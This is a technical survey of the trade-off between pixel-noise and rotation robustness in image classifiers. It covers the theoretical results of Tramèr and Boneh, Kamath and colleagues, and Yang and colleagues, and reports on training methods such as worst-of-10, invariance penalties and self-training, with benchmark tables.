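In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) arrange the features in a grid and let the adversary swap x₀ with a weak feature, so that x₀ ends up in one of N positions. For example, shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. They also make x₀ normally distributed around y instead of exactly 1 or −1, which simplifies the proof.

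With suitable settings (at least 200 weak features, and x₀ with a standard deviation of 0.5), a classifier can easily resist either attack alone. The classifier sign(x₀) makes at most 8% errors under pixel noise, but after a swap it uses whichever weak feature has replaced x₀. With 200 weak features, each has the wrong sign about 44% of the time, so an adversary who can choose from 48 of them almost always finds one that causes an error. Another classifier ignores all 49 positions and averages the remaining weak features. It makes at most 5% errors under rotations and shifts, but it fails under pixel noise.

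Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can escape this problem. For any classifier, the average of its error rates under the two attacks is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

where the O term is a gap that shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √N. The proof constructs inputs that could have come from either label:

1. Take an example with label +1. Pixel noise reverses its weak features, so its strong feature still favours +1 while its weak features now favour −1.
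2. Take an example with label −1, where both kinds of feature favour −1. Swap x₀ with a randomly chosen one of the N positions. A single value near −1 is hard to spot among many values that vary with a standard deviation of 1, so the list looks almost as if it contained only weak features.
3. The same would happen to a list whose strong feature favoured +1 and whose weak features favoured −1. After a random swap, it too would look like a list of weak features. The two scrambled lists are therefore almost indistinguishable.
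4. The adversary can exploit this by scrambling the example from step 2, then unscrambling it as if it had come from the list in step 3. In effect, it finds a value that could pass for a strong feature favouring +1 and moves it into x₀'s place.
5. The result has nearly the same distribution as the example from step 1, although the correct labels are opposite. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, so the accuracies under the two attacks add up to little more than 100%.

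For large N, no classifier does much better than one that always answers "+1", which has an error rate of 50% under both attacks. For N = 49, Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that the average of the two error rates is at least about 42.5%. A classifier with an error rate of 8% under pixel noise would therefore have an error rate of at least about 77% under rotations and shifts.

The 49 positions come from shifts, though, and rotation alone gives fewer. A point 10 pixels from the centre moves along an arc of about 10 pixels when the picture turns from −30° to 30°, and the centre doesn't move. If the gap below 50% scales as 1/√N, it grows from 7.5 points at N = 49 to about 17 at N = 10, and the minimum average error falls to roughly 33%. This is a crude extrapolation, but it suggests that the theorem sets a weaker lower bound on error for rotation than for shifts.

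### If rotation leaves the strong feature in place

In the version by Kamath and colleagues, rotation leaves x₀ in place, like the centre pixel of an image, and shifts the weak features cyclically. A quarter turn moves each weak feature a quarter of the way along the list.

This can have an effect only if the weak features differ from one another. Kamath and colleagues give them a fixed pattern of signs c₁, …, c_d, each +1 or −1, and weak feature t has mean 2c_t y/√d. A classifier that has learned the pattern for upright data will apply the wrong signs to rotated data. They show that if x₀ predicts the label barely better than chance, the best classifier for upright data is at least 97% accurate on that data but at most 85% accurate after rotation. A different classifier reaches 97% on the rotated data. So rotation lowers the accuracy of a classifier suited to upright data in this model,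 much as it does for photographs.

Their main theorem concerns two accuracies. Let A be the accuracy under the worst pixel change of up to 4/√d, and S the accuracy under a random rotation. For any η above 0:

$$A \ge 1-\eta \;\Rightarrow\; S \le \frac{\eta p}{1-p}, \qquad\qquad S \ge 1-\eta \;\Rightarrow\; A \le 1 - \frac{(1-p)(1-\eta)}{p}.$$

With p = 0.95 and η = 0.01, a classifier that is 99% accurate under pixel attack can be at most 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 19% accurate under rotation. Conversely, a classifier that is 99% accurate under rotation can be at most 1 − 0.05 × 0.99/0.95 = 94.8% accurate under pixel attack, which is only a slight restriction.

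The two limits look very different, but they are the same inequality:

$$A + \frac{1-p}{p}\,S \le 1.$$

For p = 0.95, this is A + S/19 ≤ 1. Rotation accuracy has one nineteenth the weight of pixel accuracy, so one limit looks severe and the other mild.

The theorem rules out having both accuracies above p, but both can be high if the strong feature predicts the label well. This is weaker than Kamath and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of robustness can't both be high. The classifier sign(x₀) is a counterexample to their conclusion. Rotation doesn't change x₀, so the classifier gives the same answer at every angle, and S = p. When d is above 16, a pixel change of 4/√d is too small to reverse the sign of x₀, which is 1 or −1, so A = p as well. With p = 0.95, this classifier is 95% accurate under both attacks and fully rotation invariant. It also meets the inequality exactly, since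 0.95 + 0.95/19 = 1.

The 19% limit is also less alarming than it looks, because no classifier in this model can be 99% accurate under pixel attack when p = 0.95. The attacker can leave the input unchanged, so such a classifier would need at least 99% clean accuracy, but the earlier table shows that a classifier with that much clean accuracy is at most 19% accurate under attack. By the same reasoning, accuracy under pixel attack cannot exceed p, however badly the classifier handles rotation.

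The trade-off in the model is harsher than the 94.8% limit suggests. With a budget of 4/√d, a pixel attacker can make an upright example look like a rotated example of the opposite label, so the bound from Tsipras and colleagues applies at every rotation. Averaging over rotations gives A ≤ p(1 − S)/(1 − p). A classifier with 99% accuracy under rotation can have at most 19% under pixel attack. But this is the original conflict between accuracy and pixel robustness, with rotated data in place of clean data. Reaching 99% on either kind of data requires the weak features, which the pixel attacker can reverse.

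Pixel robustness helps with rotation here in one respect. Rotation changes only the pattern of the weak features' means, and the pixel attacker can make the same change within its budget. A classifier that resists every pixel attack must therefore also handle every rotation, so S is at least A. Kamath and colleagues prove a slightly weaker form of this in their supplement. Pixel adversarial training should also lead to sign(x₀), as it does in the original model, because reversing the signs of some weak features doesn't materially affect that argument. Pixel adversarial training would therefore produce complete rotation invariance in the model that Kamath and colleagues use to explain the conflict.

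### What exact invariance implies about pixel attacks

A different argument from Kamath and colleagues needs no toy data. Suppose a classifier f is exactly invariant to a quarter turn T, so f(Tx) = f(x) for every image x. If adding a small change δ to the upright image changes the label, then adding the turned change Tδ to the turned image does too:

$$f(Tx + T\delta) = f(T(x+\delta)) = f(x+\delta) \ne f(x) = f(Tx).$$

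A quarter turn only rearranges the pixels, so Tδ has the same ℓ∞ norm as δ. The argument also works in reverse, by turning the image back. The classifier is therefore equally vulnerable on upright and turned images, and invariance alone gives no protection against pixel attacks.

At other angles, interpolation copies or averages pixels. This can't increase the largest change to any pixel, so an attack on the upright image still carries over to the turned one. An attack on the turned image may not carry over to the upright one, because blurring can remove the fine detail the attack relies on.

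The argument also doesn't imply that invariance does harm. A classifier that gives every image the same label is invariant, and no attack can change its answer. A classifier that checks whether the average brightness is above 100 is also invariant to quarter turns, but if the average is 103, darkening every pixel by 4 levels changes the label.

Invariance can reduce adversarial robustness if it forces a classifier to rely on something like average brightness. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) proves this for shifts where content that leaves one side of the image reappears on the other. In its example, one class is a white dot on a grey background and the other is a black dot on the same background, with grey as 0, white as 1 and black as −1. An ordinary linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the pixels, can put all its weight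 on the dot, so an attacker has to change the image by an ℓ2 distance of 1 to reach the boundary between the classes.

If the classifier must also give the right label wherever the dot moves, its best option is to weight every pixel equally. The distance to the boundary then shrinks to 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels. For a 28×28 picture this distance is 1/28 (about 0.036), and the attacker can cross the boundary by darkening the whole picture almost invisibly.

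Rotation moves a dot to fewer places, so by the same argument the distance shrinks less. If the dot has k possible positions, the best linear classifier spreads its weight equally over them, and the distance is 1/√k. Quarter turns of an off-centre dot give four positions and a distance of 0.5. A full circle with a radius of 10 pixels passes through about 63 positions, giving a distance of about 0.13.

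A nonlinear classifier can avoid most of this loss. For example, it could add the brightest and darkest pixel values and check whether the total is positive. Moving the dot doesn't affect the answer, and the smallest change that fools the classifier is about 0.71, which dims the white dot to 0.5 and darkens another pixel to −0.5. However, Singla and colleagues prove that an idealised, infinitely wide convolutional network that averages over positions still learns the fragile linear boundary. So, at least for the dots, the loss comes from what networks learn rather than from shift invariance itself. They also find lower pixel robustness in shift-invariant networks on real images.

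### Rotation robustness without a loss of clean accuracy

Yang and colleagues ask whether robustness to rotation must lower accuracy on unmodified images, as pixel robustness does in the toy model. They prove that it need not, under these assumptions:

- The images fall into separate sets, each containing the versions of one picture that occur in the data. No image belongs to two sets.
- All versions in a set have the same label, or the same probabilities of each label if the label is uncertain.
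- The network can represent any invariant function, and training finds the best predictor for the whole population of images rather than for a limited sample.

Suppose a set contains three equally common versions of a picture, and a predictor's expected losses on them are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The average loss is 0.4 and the worst-case loss is 0.9. The label probabilities are the same for all three versions, so the output that gives a loss of 0.1 on one would also give 0.1 on the others. Using it for all three lowers both the average and the worst-case loss to 0.1. The best predictor against worst-case rotations is therefore invariant within each set, and it also has the lowest possible loss on clean images.

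Yang and colleagues also prove a converse. If every version in a set occurs in the data, and different outputs always have different losses, then every predictor with the lowest clean loss must be invariant. With enough varied data, ordinary training should then produce invariance. CIFAR-10 doesn't meet this condition well because its photographs are mostly upright, so a network can have excellent clean accuracy without learning to classify tilted ones.

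Yang and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict the toy models, because they compare clean accuracy with robustness to rotation, while Tramèr and Boneh, and Kamath and colleagues, compare robustness to rotation with robustness to pixel noise. A classifier could become rotation invariant without losing accuracy on clean images and still be easy to fool with pixel noise, as the classifier that uses average brightness shows.

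The proof doesn't extend directly to pixel noise, because small pixel changes don't divide images into separate sets. If a pixel can change by up to 8 levels, a value of 100 can become 106, and 106 can become 112, but 100 can't become 112. The ℓ∞ balls around different images can overlap, and in the toy data the same point can lie in the balls of examples with opposite labels.

Rotations of up to 30° have a similar problem, since an upright picture can reach 20° and a picture at 20° can reach 40°, but the upright picture can't reach 40° directly. Yang and colleagues avoid this by defining each set as the versions of a picture that occur in the data, for example all those between −15° and 15°. A test that turns every image by up to 30° then covers the whole set from any starting point, but it can also turn a picture already at 15° to 45°, so it is stricter than the worst case in the theorem.

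### Newer theory based on gradients

In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) analyse the conflict without assuming a particular distribution of images. They consider very small changes, for which only the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels matters. Resisting small pixel changes requires a small g, and invariance to a transformation requires g to be perpendicular to the direction in which the transformation moves the image. They also assume that telling the classes apart requires a certain slope along some useful direction u.

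These requirements can conflict. If u partly overlaps with the direction of the transformation, an invariant classifier can't use the overlapping part and must have a steeper slope along the rest, which makes it more sensitive to pixel noise. When changes are measured by ℓ2 distance and the angle between the two directions is θ, the smallest possible gradient grows by a factor of 1/sin θ.

Xie and colleagues state the result for colour changes, not rotation, but the geometry is the same. When the two directions are 60° apart, invariance makes the smallest gradient 15% larger. If the directions were unrelated, they would be almost perpendicular, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions and rotation about a fixed centre uses only one of them. The typical increase would then be less than 0.02%. The real directions are probably somewhat related, so the size of the conflict depends on how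 much they overlap, which would have to be measured. The analysis covers only infinitesimal rotations and excludes the ℓ∞ limit used in most pixel adversarial training. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion for equivariant networks, deriving tighter bounds on their sensitivity to pixel changes.

### Which assumptions hold for photographs

The idea of strong and weak features is plausible for photographs, and pixel adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, as the toy model predicts. But the model also predicts that an adversarially trained network will be equally accurate with and without an attack, since both accuracies equal p. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was only about half as accurate under attack as on clean images, so real networks don't rely on a single feature that attacks can't affect.

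Tramèr and Boneh model rotation in a questionable way. Their rotation moves the strong feature but leaves the weak ones statistically the same, so nothing in the surroundings shows where the strong feature went. In a photograph, everything turns together, so a classifier can use a dog's head to find its ear. Tramèr and Boneh say that their data are much simpler than real images and don't necessarily show that vulnerability is inevitable. Networks they trained against both attacks also had error rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 far below the 42.5% bound.

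Their model seems partly right about shifts on MNIST, where Engstrom and colleagues found that pixel adversarial training made a network much less robust to shifts but no less robust to rotation. This fits the idea that a digit classifier trained this way relies on features in particular places, which a shift displaces more than a rotation does. However, one result on digits is weak evidence, and other explanations are possible.

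The version by Kamath and colleagues is a worse fit for photographs. It treats a rotation as a small pixel change, but real rotations change pixels by far more than the usual budget allows. It also implies that pixel adversarial training should produce rotation invariance, yet the networks they trained this way classified randomly rotated images no better than standard networks. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the measured decline in the rate of invariance, though that decline may well be real.

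The most realistic assumption behind the theorem by Yang and colleagues is that rotating an image doesn't change its label. A photograph of a truck still shows a truck after a 20° turn, and the digits in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, keep their labels under turns of up to 30°. The assumption fails for a 6 turned by 180°. SVHN also contains digits at naturally varied angles, and Yang and colleagues found that training for rotation robustness raised clean accuracy on it.

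Of the theorems' assumptions, unlimited data and a fully flexible network are the furthest from real training. Training VGG16 on rotations over the whole circle lowered its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 8 points. If a rotated photograph rarely looks like an upright photograph of something else, most of that loss should come from limited data, network size or training time. More data, a larger network or longer training could then reduce the loss, which they could not do if the conflict came from the images themselves.

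## Training on the hardest rotations

Training directly on rotated images makes a classifier far more rotation invariant, but pixel adversarial training does not. Choosing the rotations the network currently handles worst usually works better than choosing them at random. Engstrom and colleagues found that, on unseen test images, a CIFAR-10 network trained on hard rotations kept 90% of its correct labels at every tested angle within 30° of upright, while a standard network kept 27%. The invariance is incomplete, though, and evidence from other training methods suggests that it weakens outside the range of angles used in training.

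### The worst-of-10 algorithm

Ideally, the training program would find the single worst rotation of each image before every update. Grid search can do this fairly reliably, but it runs the network 775 times per image. Worst-of-10 is a cheap approximation:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. For each image, draw ten random combinations of rotation and shift from the permitted range.
3. Run the current network on all ten versions and compute the loss of each.
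4. Keep the version with the highest loss and discard the other nine.
5. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the versions kept.

Ordinary training needs one forward pass per image, which computes the prediction, and one backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights. Worst-of-10 training needs ten forward passes and one backward pass. If forward and backward passes took equal time, training would take 11/2 = 5.5 times as long, close to the factor of six that Engstrom and colleagues report. By the same arithmetic, training with the full grid would take 388 times as long.

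Ten tries often miss the worst transformations. If the network misclassifies an image under 5% of the combinations, ten draws include at least one of them 40% of the time. But the program draws ten new combinations each time it returns to the image, so it will probably find some of them over a long training run.

Engstrom and colleagues compared worst-of-10 training with rotation augmentation, using rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% for both. The table gives the results for rotation alone. Its last column shows the share of correctly classified upright images that are also classified correctly at all 31 angles.

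| | Training | Clean | Random turn | Worst turn | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.62% | 75.36% | 24.71% | 27% |
| | Augmentation | 90.02% | 91.14% | 76.33% | 85% |
| | Worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.33% | 81.82% | 90% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 75.96% | 67.90% | 44.98% | 59% |
| | Augmentation | 65.96% | 69.28% | 47.25% | 72% |
| | Worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.74% | 61.06% | 80% |

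On CIFAR-10, training on random rotations raises worst-case accuracy by 52 points, and searching for hard rotations adds another 5. On ImageNet, the search contributes more, adding 14 points to the 2 gained from random rotations. On MNIST, the search can add little because training on random rotations already reaches 98.23%, compared with 98.62% for worst-of-10 training.

The search matters more when the test combines rotations with shifts. Worst-of-10 training then beats augmentation by 69.17% to 58.90% on CIFAR-10 and by 52.76% to 32.90% on ImageNet. A test on random rotations would miss most of this difference, because the two CIFAR-10 networks differ by only about a percentage point on that test.

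### Ten points of clean accuracy

On ImageNet, augmentation lowered clean accuracy by ten points, while worst-of-10 training didn't lower it. That drop makes augmentation look less useful than it was. The augmented network's worst-case accuracy is barely above the standard network's because it classifies fewer unrotated images correctly. But of the images it does classify correctly, 72% are still classified correctly under rotation, compared with 59% for the standard network.

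Engstrom and colleagues don't explain the loss. Worst-of-10 training has the same shortage of upright images, so that shortage probably doesn't explain it. The augmented network is more accurate on randomly rotated images than on unmodified ones, so some of the loss is specific to unmodified images. Its accuracy under the worst shift is 45.72%, far below the standard network's 60.42% and almost the same as the 45.17% of a network trained without random crops, so it may also have been trained without them. Leaving crops out of standard training lowered clean accuracy by 5 points, so their absence could account for about half of the loss.

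*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses a linear model to show that augmentation can also do harm when training data is scarce. Suppose the correct answer is a weighted sum of three features, and the true weights of the first two are 1 and 0. The only training example determines the third weight but not the other two. A method that picks the smallest weights that fit the data sets the first two to 0, so it gets the first wrong by 1 and the second right.

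An extra, correctly labelled example now requires the first two weights to sum to 1. The smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5, each wrong by 0.5. If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error on new data rises from 1 to 0.25 × (1 + 10) = 2.75. More data would determine both weights and remove the problem. Consistent with this, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean accuracy lost to pixel adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows.

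This shows that a loss is possible, but it doesn't explain why worst-of-10 training didn't cause one. Other experiments suggest that a ten-point loss is unusual for rotations of this size. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a larger CIFAR-10 network with random rotations and shifts, and its clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%. Even on MNIST, where rotation can make some digits hard to tell apart, *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports a loss of only 1% to 2% on upright digits. Networks trained only on upright digits lost about 55% when the digits were rotated.

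### Voting over several rotations

Engstrom and colleagues also tried a defence that needs no change to training. It makes several copies of the input, randomly rotates each by up to 15° and shifts it by up to 5%, and returns the label the network gives most often.

Voting helps when the attacker has found a narrow range of bad angles, because most of the copies fall outside it. Suppose the network mislabels 30% of the possible copies, always with the same wrong label. A majority of 11 votes is then wrong only 8% of the time. But if it mislabels 70% of them, the majority is wrong 92% of the time, so voting makes a network with many bad angles worse. The results for rotations and shifts together fit this pattern:

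| | Training | Clean | Clean, voting | Worst case | Worst case, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.31% | 98.71% | 26.02% | 18.80% |
| | Worst-of-10, ±40° | 99.42% | 99.41% | 97.88% | 98.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.62% | 80.37% | 2.82% | 7.85% |
| | Worst-of-10, ±40° | 91.00% | 93.40% | 71.15% | 81.52% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 75.96% | 73.19% | 31.42% | 40.21% |
| | Worst-of-10, ±30° | 76.14% | 74.92% | 52.76% | 56.45% |

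The best combinations of training and voting reach 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Two of them use a network trained on turns of up to 40°. The wider range helps because the attacker can turn an image by 30° and voting can then turn it by another 15°. On CIFAR-10, voting adds 10 points for the ±40° network and 8 for the ±30° one.

Voting also raises the clean accuracy of the augmented ImageNet network from 65.96% to 72.44%. Using slightly rotated copies instead of the original image thus recovers most of the network's lost accuracy, which is further evidence that it performs particularly poorly on unmodified images.

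A program can try several rotations of an image and use the one that makes the model most confident, instead of taking a vote. *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) tests this on MNIST with models built from decision trees. Accuracy rose a lot for strongly rotated digits. It fell for upright ones because the model was sometimes more confident about a wrongly rotated copy.

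### A penalty for changing the prediction

Worst-of-10 asks the network to label the rotated image correctly. It doesn't directly ask for the same prediction before and after the rotation. Yang and colleagues add that requirement as a penalty. In one version, training minimises the average of

$$L(f(x'), y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x'), f(x)\big),$$

where x is the original image, x′ is the worst of ten transformed versions, and f gives a probability for each label. D measures how far apart the two predictions are, and the number λ sets how much this counts. For D they mainly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

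$$D(p, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

If the network gives "cat" and "dog" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on the upright image but 0.6 and 0.4 on the rotated one, the penalty is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.10. It is zero when the two predictions are identical. The penalty doesn't use the true label, so it encourages rotation invariance even on images the network misclassifies.

Yang and colleagues trained each kind of network five times and averaged the results. Worst-case accuracy here again covers rotations and shifts together:

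| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, clean | SVHN, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
| Augmentation | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| Augmentation with penalty | 89.33% | 73.50% | 96.16% | 90.69% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| Worst-of-10 with penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |

Adding the penalty to worst-of-10 raises worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.17% to 77.47%, which removes 22% of the errors. The penalty helps even more with random rotations, adding 15 points. Augmentation with the penalty gives slightly higher worst-case accuracy than worst-of-10 without it, and doesn't require running the network on ten versions of every image. On the harder CIFAR-100, worst-of-10 reaches 38.21% alone and 49.30% with a similar penalty.

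Yang and colleagues chose λ using worst-case accuracy on the test images, which slightly favours the penalised networks. This probably doesn't matter much, because the penalty helped over a wide range of values of λ.

On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training lowers clean accuracy by just over one percentage point. On SVHN, worst-of-10 training gives higher clean accuracy than standard training, with or without the penalty, as the no-trade-off theorem would suggest for photographs taken at varied angles. But plain augmentation lowered clean accuracy on SVHN by 1.5 percentage points, so varied photographs don't guarantee that every method will improve clean accuracy.

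The penalty also changes what the network learns. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) compares networks trained with augmentation, networks trained with an invariance penalty, and networks with built-in invariance. The augmented networks classified transformed images accurately, but the raw scores behind their predictions still changed a lot under the transformations, so a stable label doesn't imply that the computation behind it is invariant. With the penalty, the scores were about as stable as in the networks with built-in invariance.

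### Gradient search as a training method

Gradient search is a poor way to test a network on rotations, but Yang and colleagues found that it works well in training. They used five gradient steps from a random starting point to pick each training image's rotation and shift, then tested the networks with the full grid:

| | Worst-of-10 | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no penalty | 71.17% | 69.74% |
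| CIFAR-10, with penalty | 77.34% | 78.89% |
| SVHN, no penalty | 90.35% | 87.29% |
| SVHN, with penalty | 92.27% | 92.62% |

The two rows with the penalty use a version that computes the ordinary loss on the unmodified image, so the worst-of-10 figures differ slightly from those above.

Gradient search was still as misleading a test as before. For the CIFAR-10 network trained without the penalty, it gave an accuracy of 89.87%, 20 points above the true accuracy found by grid search.

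Yang and colleagues don't fully explain the contrast, but a likely reason is that training can work even if the search often fails. A test searches each image only once, and every bad angle it misses makes the network look more robust than it is. Training repeats the search on every pass through the training set, and these CIFAR-10 networks made about 100 passes (80,000 updates of 64 images each). Even if the search found a harmful version only one time in ten, it would find about ten for each image.

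The penalty may help because it lets the network learn from any rotated version the search finds that shifts the prediction, even if the predicted label stays correct. Without the penalty, the network learns very little from versions it already labels confidently and correctly. This would explain why gradient search overtakes worst-of-10 only when the penalty is present, though no experiment has isolated the cause.

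Kanbak and colleagues had already trained networks on transformations found with their gradient method, ManiFool, and improved accuracy under both random and worst-case transformations. Engstrom and colleagues judge this training less effective than worst-of-10 and attribute the difference to the difficulty of following gradients. The later results make that explanation less convincing, since gradient search can beat worst-of-10 when the other training choices are suited to it.

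### The errors that remain

None of these methods completely removes the angles at which networks mislabel images. After worst-of-10 training, the networks of Engstrom and colleagues still mislabel 10% of the CIFAR-10 images that they classify correctly upright, and 20% of the ImageNet ones, when each is rotated to its worst angle within 30°.

A better search during training seems to help only a little. Engstrom and colleagues expected more reliable searches to improve the results, but when Yang and colleagues raised the number of tries from 10 to 20, worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by less than one percentage point with either of two penalties, and training took about three times as long.

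The usual grid of 775 combinations also misses some errors. On CIFAR-10, a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered the measured accuracy of a worst-of-10 network from 70.35% to 68.28%, and that of a network trained with a penalty from 75.89% to 74.58%. These drops are small enough that the usual grid gives a reasonable estimate for trained networks.

Yang and colleagues also plotted which angles fooled several networks on 100 CIFAR-10 images. These angles were more scattered for the network trained on a mixture of original and rotated images without a penalty than for networks trained only on rotated images or with a penalty. Scattered errors lower the score more in a worst-case test, so this may be part of how the penalty improves it.

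### Extra images without labels

More training data should help, and people don't need to label the extra images. Raghunathan and colleagues use a method called robust self-training. They first train a standard network on the labelled images and use it to label 500,000 other photographs. They then train a new network on both sets to predict each image's label, both for the original and for rotated and shifted versions. The standard network is accurate on upright pictures, so most of its labels should be right, and the new network learns to predict the same labels when the pictures are rotated.

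| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Worst turn and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Augmentation | 95.1% | 67.7% |
| Augmentation with self-training | 95.8% | 70.9% |
| Worst-of-10 | 95.0% | 73.9% |
| Worst-of-10 with self-training | 95.8% | 75.1% |

Self-training improves both accuracies, but half a million extra photographs raise the worst-case accuracy of worst-of-10 training by only 1.2 points. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the penalty added 6.3 points without new images, although their network was smaller and had more room to improve.

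The size of the network matters too. In earlier results quoted by Raghunathan and colleagues, smaller networks scored 58.3% with augmentation and 69.2% with worst-of-10. The larger network narrowed the gap between the two methods from 11 points to 6, and self-training narrowed it to 4. So choosing hard rotations may matter less as networks and training sets grow.

### Training on 24 kinds of change

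In *Beyond Lp Norms* (2021), Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang extended this kind of training to 24 changes that might occur in camera images, including rotation, blur, random noise, changes of brightness, snow and fog. For each attack, they tried 50 random settings of one kind of change on each image and kept the worst. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet averaged 21.4% across the 24 separate attacks.

Their defence applies one randomly chosen change to each training image, with random settings and no search. This raised the average to 50.0% and clean accuracy from 68.4% to 71.8%. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the original network was trained without any augmentation, not even the usual crops.

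On a version of ImageNet reduced to ten broad classes, training on random rotations raised worst-case accuracy under rotation from 50% to 82.7%. Sehwag and colleagues also found on this dataset that training on one random version per image matched worst-of-10 with about a sixth of the computation. This conflicts with the results on CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet, where worst-of-10 was clearly better. The ten-class task may be too easy to show a difference between the methods, as MNIST nearly is. Random augmentation is still a strong choice when computing time is short, and *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) describes it as a core baseline that is hard to beat.

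Robustness to rotation carried over to similar changes but barely to different ones. On the ten-class dataset, a network trained on rotations gained 21 points on average against other geometric changes, such as shearing and rescaling, but only 2 to 5 points against noise, blur and the other groups. On the full ImageNet, training on one group of changes gave no average benefit against the others. Pixel adversarial training similarly fails to help with rotation, and a network seems to need examples of roughly the kind of change it will face.

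### Angles outside the training range

The same limit applies to rotation angles. In *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance*, Li and Cheng (2026) trained Vision Mamba, a network that reads an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet photographs randomly rotated by up to about 60° in either direction. They tested it at every multiple of 15°. Accuracy averaged 71.3% at the nine angles inside the training range and 52.9% at the fifteen outside it.

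Some ability therefore extends beyond the range, but accuracy drops by 18 points. These figures are averages at fixed angles and would be lower under a worst-case search. Li and Cheng used random rotations, and nobody appears to have tested whether a network trained with worst-of-10 does better outside its range.

Gaps inside the range are much less of a problem. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) tests this with point clouds, which record an object's shape as a set of points in three dimensions. The training objects were rotated in steps of 30°, varied by up to 8° either way, which left gaps of about 14°. The study compared the network's accuracy at each angle with that of a network that has rotation invariance built in. The two networks differed by 10.3 percentage points at the trained steps and 10.1 in the gaps, and the difference between those figures is well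 within the margin of error.

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, offer an explanation for both results. They trained three kinds of network on MNIST digits rotated to eight evenly spaced angles, but left out the upright pose of one digit. For example, the training set might contain 5s at every angle except upright, and the other digits at all eight angles. A network that had learned a general rule that rotating a digit doesn't change its label should recognise an upright 5.

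All three networks did much worse on the missing pose than on ordinary test digits, and training for over 1,000 passes didn't help. They succeeded only when the training angles were close enough together. Perin and Deny's theory, which treats networks as infinitely wide, explains this by showing that the networks classify a new image by its similarity to training images. Small gaps in the training angles are therefore harmless, but an upright 5 is hard to classify if the nearest training 5s are 45° away.

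### Unfamiliar kinds of image

Learned invariance is less certain to carry over to a different kind of image than to new images from the training collection. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes simple networks trained on quarter turns of either handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing. Each network's output varied more under rotation on the kind of picture it wasn't trained on. By contrast, *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) reports that small two-layer networks trained on MNIST were almost as invariant on a completely different dataset.

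*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) reports a result between those of the other two studies. Convolutional networks trained with rotation augmentation kept much of their invariance on unfamiliar images, far more than untrained networks but slightly less than networks with rotation equivariance built in. All three studies used augmentation and measured how much the outputs changed, so they don't show how many images would still be classified correctly at their worst-case rotation. The 2022 comparison suggests that a network with built-in equivariance is the better choice when invariance is critical and the images may be unlike those in training.

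## Training against pixel changes and rotations together

Pixel adversarial training and training on rotations each work against their own kind of change, so researchers have trained single networks on both. These networks resist both attacks far better than networks trained on only one. But so far they have not matched specialised networks against either attack, and some lose a lot of accuracy on unaltered images.

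### "Max" and "avg" training

For each training image, Tramèr and Boneh compute one version with PGD noise and another with the worst of ten random rotations and shifts. Their "max" strategy trains only on the version with the higher loss, while their "avg" strategy trains on both with equal weight. If the loss is 0.3 on the noisy version and 2.0 on the rotated one, max training uses only the 2.0 loss, and avg training uses the mean, 1.15. Max training suits defense against an attacker who can pick the more harmful attack for each image.

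The noise limit was 0.3 of the full pixel range on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, half the usual budget. Rotations went up to 30° and shifts up to 3 pixels. In the results below, the "mean" columns average a network's accuracies under the two attacks, and the "both" columns give the share of images it classifies correctly under either attack:

| Training | MNIST, mean | MNIST, both | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10, both |
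|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise only | 45.8% | 0.2% | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts only | 47.3% | 0.0% | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Avg | 87.3% | 82.9% | 73.0% | 65.2% |
| Max | 87.6% | 83.8% | 72.4% | 65.7% |
| Ideal without any conflict | 93.0% | 91.4% | 76.8% | 71.0% |

The last row is calculated from the specialised networks. On MNIST, one is 91.4% accurate under noise and the other is 94.6% accurate under rotations and shifts. A single network that matched each one against its own attack would average 93.0% and could resist both attacks on at most 91.4% of digits.

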